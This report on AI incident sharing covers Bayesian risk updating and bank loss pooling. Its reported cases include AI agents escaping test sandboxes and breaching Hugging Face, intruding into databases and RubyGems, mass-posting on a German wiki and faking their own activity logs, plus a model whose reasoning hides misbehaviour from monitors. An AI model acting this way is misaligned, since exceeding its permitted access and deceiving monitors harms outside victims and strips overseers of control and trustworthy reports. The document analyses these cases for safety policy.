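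Most shared causes are less clear-cut than a shared supplier. Developers use similar training methods and some of the same public software, so their failures are partly linked. By a rough statistical formula, n developers whose results have a correlation of r provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten developers count as 1.8 independent ones, so ten clean records are much less reassuring than they look. Adding more developers could never raise that figure above two.

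There is some evidence from finance that failures cluster. Chernobai, Jorion and Yu found that operational losses across the industry bunched together more than their model of loss frequency predicted, though many people had assumed that one bank's losses had little to do with another's. Shared causes would explain this, but so could separate causes that happened to worsen at the same time.

### The first incident of its kind

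In the examples so far, one more incident at another developer changes the estimate modestly. That is right for kinds of incidents the industry has seen before, but a new kind can justify a far larger change.

Shevchenko and Wüthrich give the example of an event that happens on average once in 100 years, but happens by chance in the two years since a bank started keeping records. From its records alone, the bank would estimate one event every two years, which is "clearly overestimated", but it would also be wrong to ignore the event. The gamma-Poisson model gives an estimate in between. Suppose the bank's experts had put the rate at once in 100 years, and were as confident as if they had watched for 100 years and seen one event. After the new event, the estimate is (1 + 1) / (100 + 2), or about once in 51 years. One event should change the estimate more if the company knew less beforehand.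 If the experts had given the same rate but were only as confident as if they had watched for ten years, the estimate would become (0.1 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about once in 11 years.

Companies often aren't sure whether a new kind of incident can happen at all. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that current models can't break out of a sealed test environment, and thinks that if they can, they would do so once in 100,000 runs. Its overall estimate is therefore 0.1 breakouts per 100,000 runs. If a peer with similar models then reports a breakout, and the report is certainly right, the developer can no longer believe that breakouts are impossible, and its estimate should rise tenfold, to 1 per 100,000 runs.

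The developer's estimate of the chance that its own models could break out should rise a little less if the report might be mistaken, or if the breakout might depend on something specific to the other developer. Suppose there was a 5% chance of such a report if the developer's own models couldn't break out, and a 63% chance if they could. The estimate then rises from 10% to 58%. A second, independent report would raise it to 95%, and a third would barely change it. A developer that reacts strongly to the first incident of a kind and calmly to the fifth may therefore be reasoning well, even if outsiders think it has just become used to such incidents.

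Lowenstein Sandler wrote of the Hugging Face breach that two disclosures in nine days did not establish "an industry pattern" but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". A developer that had never taken the possibility seriously therefore had good reason to change its estimate a lot, while one that had already watched its own models escape from a test environment had much less to learn.

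But the argument is easy to abuse, because any event is the first of its kind if you describe it in enough detail. No AI agents had attacked Hugging Face to learn about a test's scorer, but agents had exploited flaws in tests before. A company that wants to avoid alarm can also choose a category so broad that nothing is new. A company can guard against both abuses by writing down beforehand which kinds of event it considers impossible or nearly so.

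It's also easy to forget how many companies could have had the incident. If ten developers each have a serious incident once every twenty years on average, a given developer has about a 5% chance of having one this year, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 39%. So when another developer has a rare incident, a developer judging its own risk should take into account all the companies that had no incident, not only its own year without one.

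### How banks used one another's losses

Banks have tried to do all this with real money at stake. Basel II, a set of international rules from the 2000s, required them to hold capital against operational losses, which come from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. Examples include fraud, rogue trading and computer failures. Under the "advanced measurement approach", a bank could use its own statistical model to calculate how much capital it needed to cover a year's losses in all but the worst year in a thousand.

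No bank could work that out from a few years of its own records, which contained many small losses and hardly any huge ones. The rules therefore required each bank to use its own losses, relevant losses at other banks, expert judgement about possible scenarios, and an assessment of its business and controls. South Africa's version, as published by Acts Online, requires outside data when a bank may be exposed to "infrequent, yet potentially severe, losses". The data must include the size, causes and circumstances of the loss, and the scale of the business where it happened. A bank needs these details to judge whether the loss is relevant to it.

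Specialist companies sold databases of losses collected from news reports and court filings. Banks also pooled records through consortia. ORX (2016), the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association, is a not-for-profit industry body in this field.

Despite the requirement, banks disagreed on how much outside losses should count. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) covers 42 banks that used the advanced approach or were serious candidates for it. Only 17 put outside losses directly into their calculations, and at those banks outside losses accounted for a median of 37% of the capital. None of the seven Japanese banks used them directly. Other banks used them indirectly, to help experts develop scenarios. An earlier Committee survey found that some banks used their own records to estimate how often losses happened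 and other banks' records to estimate how large they could be. AI developers could do something similar, since a company may know from its own logs how often its models attempt something forbidden but not how bad the worst case would be.

#### Adjusting for size

A large bank has more chances to lose money than a small one, so Lambrigger and colleagues gave each bank a scaling factor based on measures such as its income, number of transactions or staff. A bank's expected number of losses is its scaling factor times its underlying rate, and they pooled only the underlying rates.

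The size of each loss needs adjusting too. In *Scaling models for the severity and frequency of external operational loss data*, Dahen and Dionne (2010) estimated which characteristics explained the size of a loss, then used the result to build a formula that converts a loss at one bank into the equivalent loss at another. An earlier version of the paper lists these characteristics as the bank's size, its location, the line of business and the type of risk. They built a separate model for the frequency of losses, which allows for many banks having none.

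#### Correcting for what goes unreported

Public databases have a more serious flaw, because journalists and companies are more likely to report a big loss than a small one. De Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2003) tried to correct for this in *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*, a non-peer-reviewed working paper. They used two commercial databases of American losses above $1 million to jointly estimate the true distribution of loss sizes and how the chance of a report rises with size. By their estimate, a $5 million loss had a 10% chance of appearing in a database, an $86 million loss 50%, and a $500 million loss 80%.

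The correction for unreported losses counted each reported $5 million loss as about ten losses, and each reported $500 million loss as only slightly more than one. This lowered the 99th-percentile loss from $300 million to just over $20 million.

Someone who reads only the public record would therefore overestimate how bad a typical incident is and underestimate how many there are, because most of the small ones are missing. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues talked to banks instead of trying to get the number of incidents from the databases. Those conversations suggested that a typical large international bank had 50 to 80 losses above $1 million a year. The worst cases can also be missing. Shevchenko and Wüthrich point out that the records usually leave out banks that collapsed.

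The correction has limits that matter for AI. Nobody can observe the unreported losses, so the result depends on assuming the right shape for both curves. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found that reported losses differed between lines of business, but they couldn't tell whether the real losses differed or only the reporting. Anyone comparing AI developers has the same problem, because a company with many public incidents may be careless or just open about them. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues also left to later research the question of how a bank with unusually good or bad controls should adjust the industry's figures.

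#### Why regulators gave up on the models

In a 2006 interview that Lambrigger and colleagues quote, a senior risk executive said of mixing internal and external data, "I don't think anybody has a solution for that at the moment." The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed to abolish the advanced approach because it was too complex and because banks modelled their risks so differently that nobody could compare the results. This had damaged confidence in the capital figures. *Basel op risk modelling blow shifts focus to Pillar 2*, a trade press article, describes large swings from one quarter to the next even within single banks, and blames them partly on outside losses.

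The replacement was a single formula based on a bank's financial statements and its own past losses. It no longer used other banks' losses. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested the proposal in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* and found that it did not respond properly to changes in a bank's risks. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that banks kept their old models in use and planned to redeploy them for a different part of the capital rules.

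The Committee complained that banks were hard to compare, but it did not claim that other banks' losses carry no information. Still, the banks' experience is a reason to be wary of letting each company decide how much outside incidents count. Two banks could apply respectable mathematics to the same outside losses and reach very different capital figures. A developer that rates its own risk has the same freedom and a similar interest in a low figure.

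### What AI developers would need

Developers would need to agree on what to count before they could copy even the simplest part of the banks' method. The choice of denominator can greatly change an incident rate. Anthropic's July review gives about 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs. Its wider search of about 481 million transcripts gives a rate some 2,500 times lower, because most of those transcripts came from activities with little opportunity for a break-in. Another developer can't calculate a rate from Gemini's three break-ins without knowing how many runs there were and how many had a live internet connection.

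Banks could also measure every loss in dollars and sort it into a standard grid of eight business lines and seven types of event. AI incidents have no natural unit of harm. Anthropic considered Opus 4.7's entry into a company's database more serious than Mythos 5's release of malicious code, and another company might reasonably disagree. Without a common measure of severity, nobody can fit a curve like de Fontnouvelle's, linking an incident's severity to its chance of becoming public.

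The small number of companies is harder to fix. If only 5 to 15 companies are comparable, the data can show little about how similar they are, as the five-peer example illustrates. People then have to estimate the similarity themselves, and those people work for the companies. Lambrigger and colleagues assumed that a bank's experts were unbiased on average, and remarked that only the regulator might notice if they weren't, because only the regulator could see the whole market. An outside body with access to every AI developer's incident counts and risk estimates could look for the same kind of bias.

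A developer can still do a rough version alone. It can write down its estimate before it learns the details of another developer's incident, then recalculate it under several assumptions about how similar the companies are. In the table's example, the results ranged from 0.33 to 1 incident per 100,000 runs. If the developer would add the same safeguard at either end of that range, it can do so without first deciding how similar the companies are.

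## What a developer can find out about incidents elsewhere

A developer hears about only some of what goes wrong at other companies, and may miss much of what goes wrong in its own tests. The calculations above did not adjust for either gap. A competitor learns of an incident only if someone at the company where it happened notices it, recognises it as a safety failure, decides to tell outsiders, and gives them enough detail to be useful. Incidents drop out at every step, and mild ones usually drop out more often than grave ones. Like the banks' loss databases, the public record of AI incidents therefore contains too few incidents, and too high a proportion of them are grave.

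### Incidents that nobody notices

A developer's detection rate is the share of its own incidents that it notices. A developer can't calculate this rate from its records alone, because its count leaves out the incidents it missed. The rate can be low even at a company that keeps good records. Evidence of Anthropic's January 2026 break-in was in the company's own files for about seven months before staff found it.

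The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* pointed out that legal duties to report begin only when a company knows about an incident, and that almost no other developer could have run a search on Anthropic's scale. A company that searches less will therefore have fewer incidents to report, and someone comparing developers by their known incidents could mistake the most careful company for the most accident-prone.

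Serious incidents are often easier to notice because their victims may complain. But victims can miss them too, and at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice the intrusion.

Newer models may also be harder to monitor. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that Astra's "chain of thought", the written reasoning that the company's monitoring partly relies on, could reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour. If a developer catches fewer incidents for this reason, it will appear to be getting safer.

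### Incidents under another name

Even when employees notice something, they may not treat it as an incident, or the managers who have to respond may not see its importance, as with the agents' message board at OpenAI.

How a developer classifies an incident can affect when other developers hear about it. OpenAI treated the agents' posts on a German wiki as "misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from the goals, instructions or limits people have set for a model. It treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, for which companies have an established procedure. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepted this distinction as real, since only the breach had security consequences for another company. But the distinction also meant that other developers heard about the breach in July and the wiki posts in September.

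According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI said it didn't disclose the wiki posts because they didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The second reason makes sense if the aim is to tell researchers about new kinds of behaviour, but it is a serious problem for a developer trying to estimate how often something happens. If a company reports only the first case of each kind, outsiders can't tell whether it had one case or fifty.

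Companies also don't share a definition of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as well as events that caused real harm, but notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Two companies with identical logs could therefore report different numbers of incidents without either being dishonest.

### Incidents that companies keep to themselves

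The disclosure rate is the share of noticed incidents that a developer tells others about. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. NDTV adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages.

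The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, reported incidents months after they happened. Long delays can have different causes. Anthropic was unaware of its incidents for most of that time, whereas Google, by Irregular's account, knew for weeks.

A company has less choice about disclosing an incident when the victim has already gone public, as Hugging Face had. This is one reason grave incidents are more likely to become known. Suppose the industry has 100 mild incidents and five grave ones in a year, and that 5% of the mild ones and 80% of the grave ones become public. The public would hear of five mild incidents and four grave ones, so grave incidents would make up 44% of the known incidents but under 5% of all incidents.

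The two errors, undercounting incidents and overestimating the harm from each, partly cancel out in an estimate of total harm, but they still distort a developer's choice between guarding against frequent small failures and preparing for a rare large one.

Serious incidents also tend to become public first. The Hugging Face breach did, and milder cases followed over the next two months. But a serious incident may involve an outside victim and a long investigation, so a company can have good reasons to publish a simpler case sooner.

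### Missing details

A disclosure may still leave out what other developers most need. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what outsiders didn't know in the days after OpenAI's announcement: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how the models differed from those on sale, and how much work it took to stop them. A competitor needs the same facts to decide whether the breach could have happened in its own tests.

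When details are missing, a nervous developer may overestimate its own risk by assuming that the other company's tests were just like its own, and a complacent one may underestimate it by assuming they were badly run.

Disclosures rarely include the number of runs, which other developers need to calculate an incident rate. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that its six reports from September 2026 did not reflect how often misalignment occurs.

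### Allowing for missing incidents

In the earlier example of fairly similar companies, where a and b were both 2, a developer with 100,000 runs without an incident estimated its own rate at 2 / 3, or 0.67 incidents per 100,000 runs.

Now suppose the peers disclose only half their incidents. Their true average is two per 100,000 runs. If each peer leaves out the same share, every company's true rate is double what it seemed, but the companies are just as alike as before, so a stays at 2 and b falls to 1. Suppose also that the developer notices only a fifth of its own incidents. Its 100,000 clean runs are then worth only as much as 20,000 runs with perfect monitoring. In units of 100,000 runs, its effective exposure is 0.2, and its estimate becomes:

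(2 + 0) / (1 + 0.2) = 1.67

The new estimate is two and a half times the original. The chance of at least one incident in the next 100,000 runs rises from 44% to 70%. But the developer has only about a 27% chance of noticing one, so it will probably see no incidents again and may take this as proof that the higher estimate was wrong.

Correcting only for the incidents that peers leave out would give an estimate of 1, and correcting only for the developer's own poor detection would give 0.91. If the peers also notice just a fifth of their incidents, only a tenth of their incidents become public, so b is 0.2 and the estimate is 5. In this example, uncertainty about reporting matters more than uncertainty about how similar the companies are, which moved the estimate only between 0.33 and 1.

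If other developers go from disclosing half their incidents to disclosing all of them, the public count doubles even though nothing has become more dangerous. Some of the rise in known incidents after July 2026 came from companies searching old records, so a developer that took the whole rise as a sign of worsening models would give it too much weight. But a developer that had taken the earlier lack of reports as evidence of safety would have underestimated the risk until then.

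### What the law requires

Reporting laws could fill some of these gaps, but they mostly cover rare and severe cases, and the reports go to governments.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Do other developers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": mostly cases with injury or catastrophic harm, plus some cases of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger | Not directly. It goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
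| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition | 72 hours | Not directly. It goes to the state |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Five days for a breach, 15 for the other harms | Not directly. It goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities |

The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts it with the tiered deadlines elsewhere. Illinois has passed SB 315, which uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

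California's definition was broader before the bill was amended. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists a change that restricted some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". This removed near misses from those categories, although they are often the best warning another company could get. Even a complete set of the reports the law requires would therefore be tilted towards the worst cases.

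Arnold and Llerena found that the state laws require incident reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. From 2027, California's emergency office must also compile an anonymised yearly summary, but it can only cover what companies send in. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Reports may also eventually go somewhere other than California, because the statute lets the office accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, even if those rules don't require a report to the state.

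### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, though it might seem the most obvious of that summer's incidents to report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, uses the breach to show how much the current rules miss.

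Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, traced this to Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, who spoke at the August hearing. A spokesperson for the office later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Arnold and Llerena worked through the definition in more detail. Three of its four categories require actual harm that the breach didn't cause, so only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply. That category has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but it arguably didn't cover this case, because OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena were less sure that the agents had deceived anyone, since nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether they had tried to hide what they did. The condition about catastrophic risk looked hardest to meet, because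 the breach had injured nobody and done limited financial damage.

Snow gave his view on 10 August, 16 days before OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation came out. According to Mission Local, the investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding makes the case for deception stronger than it looked in July, but doesn't settle whether there was a catastrophic risk. A company may need a long investigation to determine whether an incident meets the definition, but reports are meant to inform officials before such questions are settled.

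According to GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation, and they don't require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that no US transparency law so far would have covered the wiki posts, and The Next Web concluded that the posts didn't clearly fit any category in the EU code.

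The legal threshold for reporting an incident doesn't determine whether the incident is relevant to a competitor. California decided only that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, not whether the same thing could happen at Google.

#### GovAI's proposals

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. A company could then no longer leave out an event just because it happened in a test or did no damage, which would deal with much of the classification problem.

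GovAI would specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, so that incidents can be investigated later. It would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, someone would check that they had fixed them, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. GovAI would also try out "safe harbours", which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

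Together, these measures address most of the ways incidents get lost, but they are weak on detection. GovAI recommends keeping data but doesn't include regular searches of it in its recommendations, and storing transcripts was not enough for Anthropic to notice its January break-in.

### Voluntary arrangements

Until the law changes, developers depend mostly on what their competitors choose to tell them. OpenAI used to publish findings about misalignment irregularly, often waiting until it had several for one report or adding them to a new model's system card. The company set up a regular process in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide what to do with it.

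Under the framework, OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, as Fried and Sabin reported. More complex cases have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. These will generally involve third parties, so another incident like the Hugging Face breach would probably have no publication deadline. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. Employees who disagree with a decision to withhold a case can appeal to senior leaders.

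Other developers should now hear about simple cases within weeks instead of months. But OpenAI still decides which cases to publish, and it is not obliged to meet its targets. It has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model bypasses security controls, a rule that would also cover its competitors.

#### Private exchange between developers

Companies can also share information without publishing it. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the largest AI developers, signed an agreement to exchange safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes the agreement. Six companies have taken part in the pilot exchange: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

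The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to access or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as offensive hacking. A model's escape from a test environment would probably fit one of these categories, but an outside supplier's misconfigured test might not. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their monitoring or look for flaws in their own systems.

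The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) found it unclear how companies were implementing and using the agreement. The Forum has since reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gave no examples that outsiders could check. The known warnings in the summer of 2026 came through other channels. Anthropic credited OpenAI's public announcement, and Irregular notified its customers directly. The Forum's members may still have exchanged useful details in private. If so, a developer's reaction to a public incident could look excessive or careless to outsiders because the developer knew more than they did.

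In August 2026, a much larger group, an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations led by the chip maker Nvidia, proposed another exchange, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The draft calls for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, joint analysis, and independent governance so that no single company controls the findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in the article, expects the near misses to be the most valuable part. Companies usually don't publish an agent's failed attempt to get past a boundary, although other companies may be running similar agents.

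Developers might also examine each other's models. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* relays a report that the two companies are discussing a binding agreement to do this. It would cover only models already on sale, so each company could learn how the other's products behave but not what happens in the other's internal tests, where the Hugging Face breach began.

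### Discoveries by outsiders

Some incidents become known because outsiders happen to find traces of them. The German wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE, so the agents' thousands of posts stood out. Researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. The posts might have been much harder to spot on a busy website, and outsiders would have had nothing to examine if the posts had been on a private server.

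Outsiders may also be unable to tell whose agents they have found. Transluce, for example, could not tell whose agents were behind the attempts on Canada's national archives. An incident that nobody can trace to a developer doesn't appear in any developer's record, even if the incident is widely known.

These findings partly correct the bias towards serious incidents, since outsiders have published failed attempts and odd behaviour that did little harm. But they have their own bias. Researchers have found a lot of activity that they attribute to OpenAI. In September, some said its agents had used at least ten websites that the company hadn't disclosed. OpenAI may have had more incidents than its competitors, or its agents may have left more recognisable traces and attracted more scrutiny. Before concluding from this that it is safer than OpenAI, a developer should check whether anyone has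 searched as hard for its own agents.

### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

Airlines and nuclear operators faced this problem decades ago, and in both industries people died or nearly died because one operator's warning didn't reach another. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same terrain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

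The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of hazards and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

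The nuclear industry's exchange also followed a missed warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it hadn't done so by March 1979, when a similar sequence partly melted the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That December, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which analyses incidents, sends the lessons to every utility, and inspects plants to see whether they have acted on those lessons.

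It's hard to say how much these systems have helped. Flying and nuclear power in the United States became safer in the following decades, but equipment, training and regulation improved at the same time. The aviation reports help identify hazards but can't reliably show how common they are, because reporting is voluntary. The nuclear exchange has failed to prevent serious damage at least once. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, although the industry had known about leaks of this kind at other plants.

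AI developers would also find these systems hard to copy. Removing a pilot's name from a report can protect the pilot because there are so many pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed report could reveal which company it came from. AI developers compete for the same customers, while nuclear operators in 1979 mostly served separate regions and had little to fear from helping one another. The Frontier Model Forum's published description of its agreement includes no inspections like the nuclear institute's.

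Other industries offer several designs for incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine cases from safety-critical industries, and how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also favours a combination. A mandatory system can collect serious incidents from companies that would rather hide them, while a confidential one can pick up near misses that legal definitions don't cover.

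### Arguments against fuller sharing

Security is a good reason to withhold some details for a while. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, and publishing a full description before the software's maker fixed it would have helped criminals. But a company can announce that an incident happened, or tell other developers privately, without publishing instructions for an attack. Krell also points out that many agent failures have no patch to wait for, because the problem is how the model behaves. In those cases, a developer that waits for a complete fix might never disclose anything.

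Companies also worry that a candid report will become evidence against them. After the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general reportedly opened an investigation, and 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information may face more scrutiny than those that don't. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbours. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. But if a safe harbour is too generous, a company could escape responsibility for real harm by reporting it. Protecting the report but leaving victims free to sue over the incident would avoid most of this problem.

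Competition law is a weaker objection. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that developers who agree to slow down together could break US antitrust law, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Telling a competitor about a flaw in a test environment is very different from agreeing to limit development. Still, companies could reveal product plans while discussing an incident, and the Forum says it built its system with antitrust rules in mind. Its limits on how members may use the information help reduce that risk.

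The Forum objects to broad mandatory reporting. It argues that officials would receive so many trivial reports that they might overlook the important ones, and that companies would share less with each other if doing so could trigger a legal duty. It therefore prefers voluntary channels for near misses. This argument is less persuasive because voluntary disclosure fell short in 2026, when outsiders had to reveal the wiki posts. The Forum also represents companies that would have to file the reports. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report less urgent events periodically, in anonymous and aggregated form, and save rapid reports for the most severe cases.

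### Singapore's proposed pilot

In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for stronger controls on frontier AI, including shared reporting of serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China had signed (The Independent Singapore, *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*). On 13 October, Ng (2026) reported in *Singapore International Cyber Week* that countries had asked Anthropic and OpenAI at a closed meeting for faster reporting when AI systems carry out cyberattacks.

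Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, made a more specific proposal on 28 October, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. He suggested a small pilot in which interested countries would agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that he modelled the idea on aviation and wanted near misses included. Participation would be voluntary, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*.

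Wong also wanted to draw on reports from governments and businesses that use AI models, a source the existing rules largely ignore. These users see failures that the developers may never hear about. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, make a similar case for independent reporting on open models and AI agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A frontier developer that studied only incidents at other frontier developers would miss this evidence.

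Finland and Norway, which hosted the October meeting, said expert-level talks would follow but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). The talks will have to settle whether developers can see the reports or only governments can.

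## Why vivid, recent or nearby incidents can count for too much

Even if developers could read every incident report in the industry, they would remember some far better than others. An attack on a company by seven hundred AI agents is easier to remember than a badly configured test server, and staff at another developer may still be talking about the attack when they estimate how likely various failures are. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how memory affects such estimates, and economists have looked for the same effect in decisions that cost people money.

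### Judging by what comes to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because people remember common things more easily than rare ones. It goes wrong when an example is memorable for some other reason.

In one of their ten studies, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some recordings had 19 names of very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 of less famous men. On others, the men were the famous ones. Of the 99 listeners who judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners tried to write down the names, and on average they remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. The wrong answers therefore matched what people could remember. Because the lists had nearly equal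 numbers of men and women, the experiment shows the direction of the error but not how large it can be. In two of the other studies, paying people for correct answers did not eliminate the errors.

Tversky and Kahneman thought the same thing happened with one-off events. They wrote that many drivers who see an overturned car by the road feel for a while that an accident is more likely. They offered this as a common experience and did not measure it.

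Another of their examples is closer to a developer's problem. A clinician judging whether a depressed patient might attempt suicide thinks of past patients who did, because those cases are the hardest to forget. If the new patient resembles them, the clinician may overestimate the danger, having forgotten the many similar patients who never made an attempt. If the new patient resembles none of them, the clinician may wrongly conclude that there is little danger. Availability can mislead a developer in the same two ways when it compares its own tests with OpenAI's before the Hugging Face breach. It might overweight the breach because it notices the same kind of sandbox and forgets how many similar sandboxes have held, or underweight it because it notices a different kind and stops worrying.

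A memorable event can also limit what people prepare for. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by Kates in which people who managed land on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst they needed to consider. A developer that plans for another Hugging Face breach might likewise fail to prepare for anything bigger.

### Salience theory

The availability heuristic predicts the direction of an error but not its size. *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2012) presents a mathematical model of how people choose between gambles when some outcomes attract more attention than others.

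The model compares what two gambles would pay in each possible situation. A situation stands out more when the two payoffs are further apart, and a given gap stands out less when both payoffs are large. The gap between $0 and $100 is therefore more striking than the gap between $2,400 and $2,500. One formula with both properties is:

salience = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ)

Here x and y are the two payoffs, and θ is a small positive number.

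Suppose someone can choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth $9 more on average, but most people in experiments take the certain money. In the model, the situation where the gamble pays nothing stands out most, followed by the one where it pays $2,500 and then the one where both options pay $2,400.

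The person then gives less weight to outcomes that stand out less. For each step down the ranking, the model multiplies the weight by a number called δ (delta), which lies between 0 and 1, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%. If δ is 1, there is no distortion. If δ is 0.7, the average gain of $33 from the extra $100 feels like $23.10. That is less than the average loss of $24 from the 1% chance of getting nothing, so the person refuses the gamble.

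Now take a case with two outcomes, a serious incident with a true probability of 2% and no incident with a probability of 98%. If the incident stands out more, the person acts as if its probability were:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × δ)

If the incident stands out more, a 2% chance of it counts as 2.8% when δ is 0.7 and 6.4% when δ is 0.3. But if the uneventful outcome stands out more, perhaps because a manager is thinking about the money from an early launch, δ reduces the weight of the incident, and the 2% counts as 1.4% or 0.6%. The theory can therefore predict either too little or too much concern about a rare disaster.

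The distortion is proportionally largest for rare events. With δ at 0.7, a 50% chance counts as 59%, an increase of less than a fifth, while a 2% chance grows by about two-fifths. With two outcomes, the model multiplies a probability by at most 1 / δ, which is about 1.4 when δ is 0.7. Bordalo and colleagues found a value of about 0.7 consistent with their experiments, though they stress that this is not a formal calibration. If it is roughly right, salience alone could not turn an estimate of 2% into 20%, so a developer whose estimate rises tenfold after a peer incident must have had some other reason. That reason can be a good one, as the example of the first reported breakout showed.

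Applying the theory to a developer's risk estimate takes it beyond its original scope, because it concerns choices between gambles with known probabilities, and a developer doesn't know its own. The theory also describes how much weight someone gives an outcome when choosing, which may differ from how likely they believe it is. A manager could sincerely write "2%" in a risk report and then spend money as if the figure were 6.4%. And in the model, only payoffs make an outcome stand out. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that past experience may also matter, but they leave it out. Their equations therefore give no extra weight to recent or nearby incidents, and evidence for that effect has to come from elsewhere.

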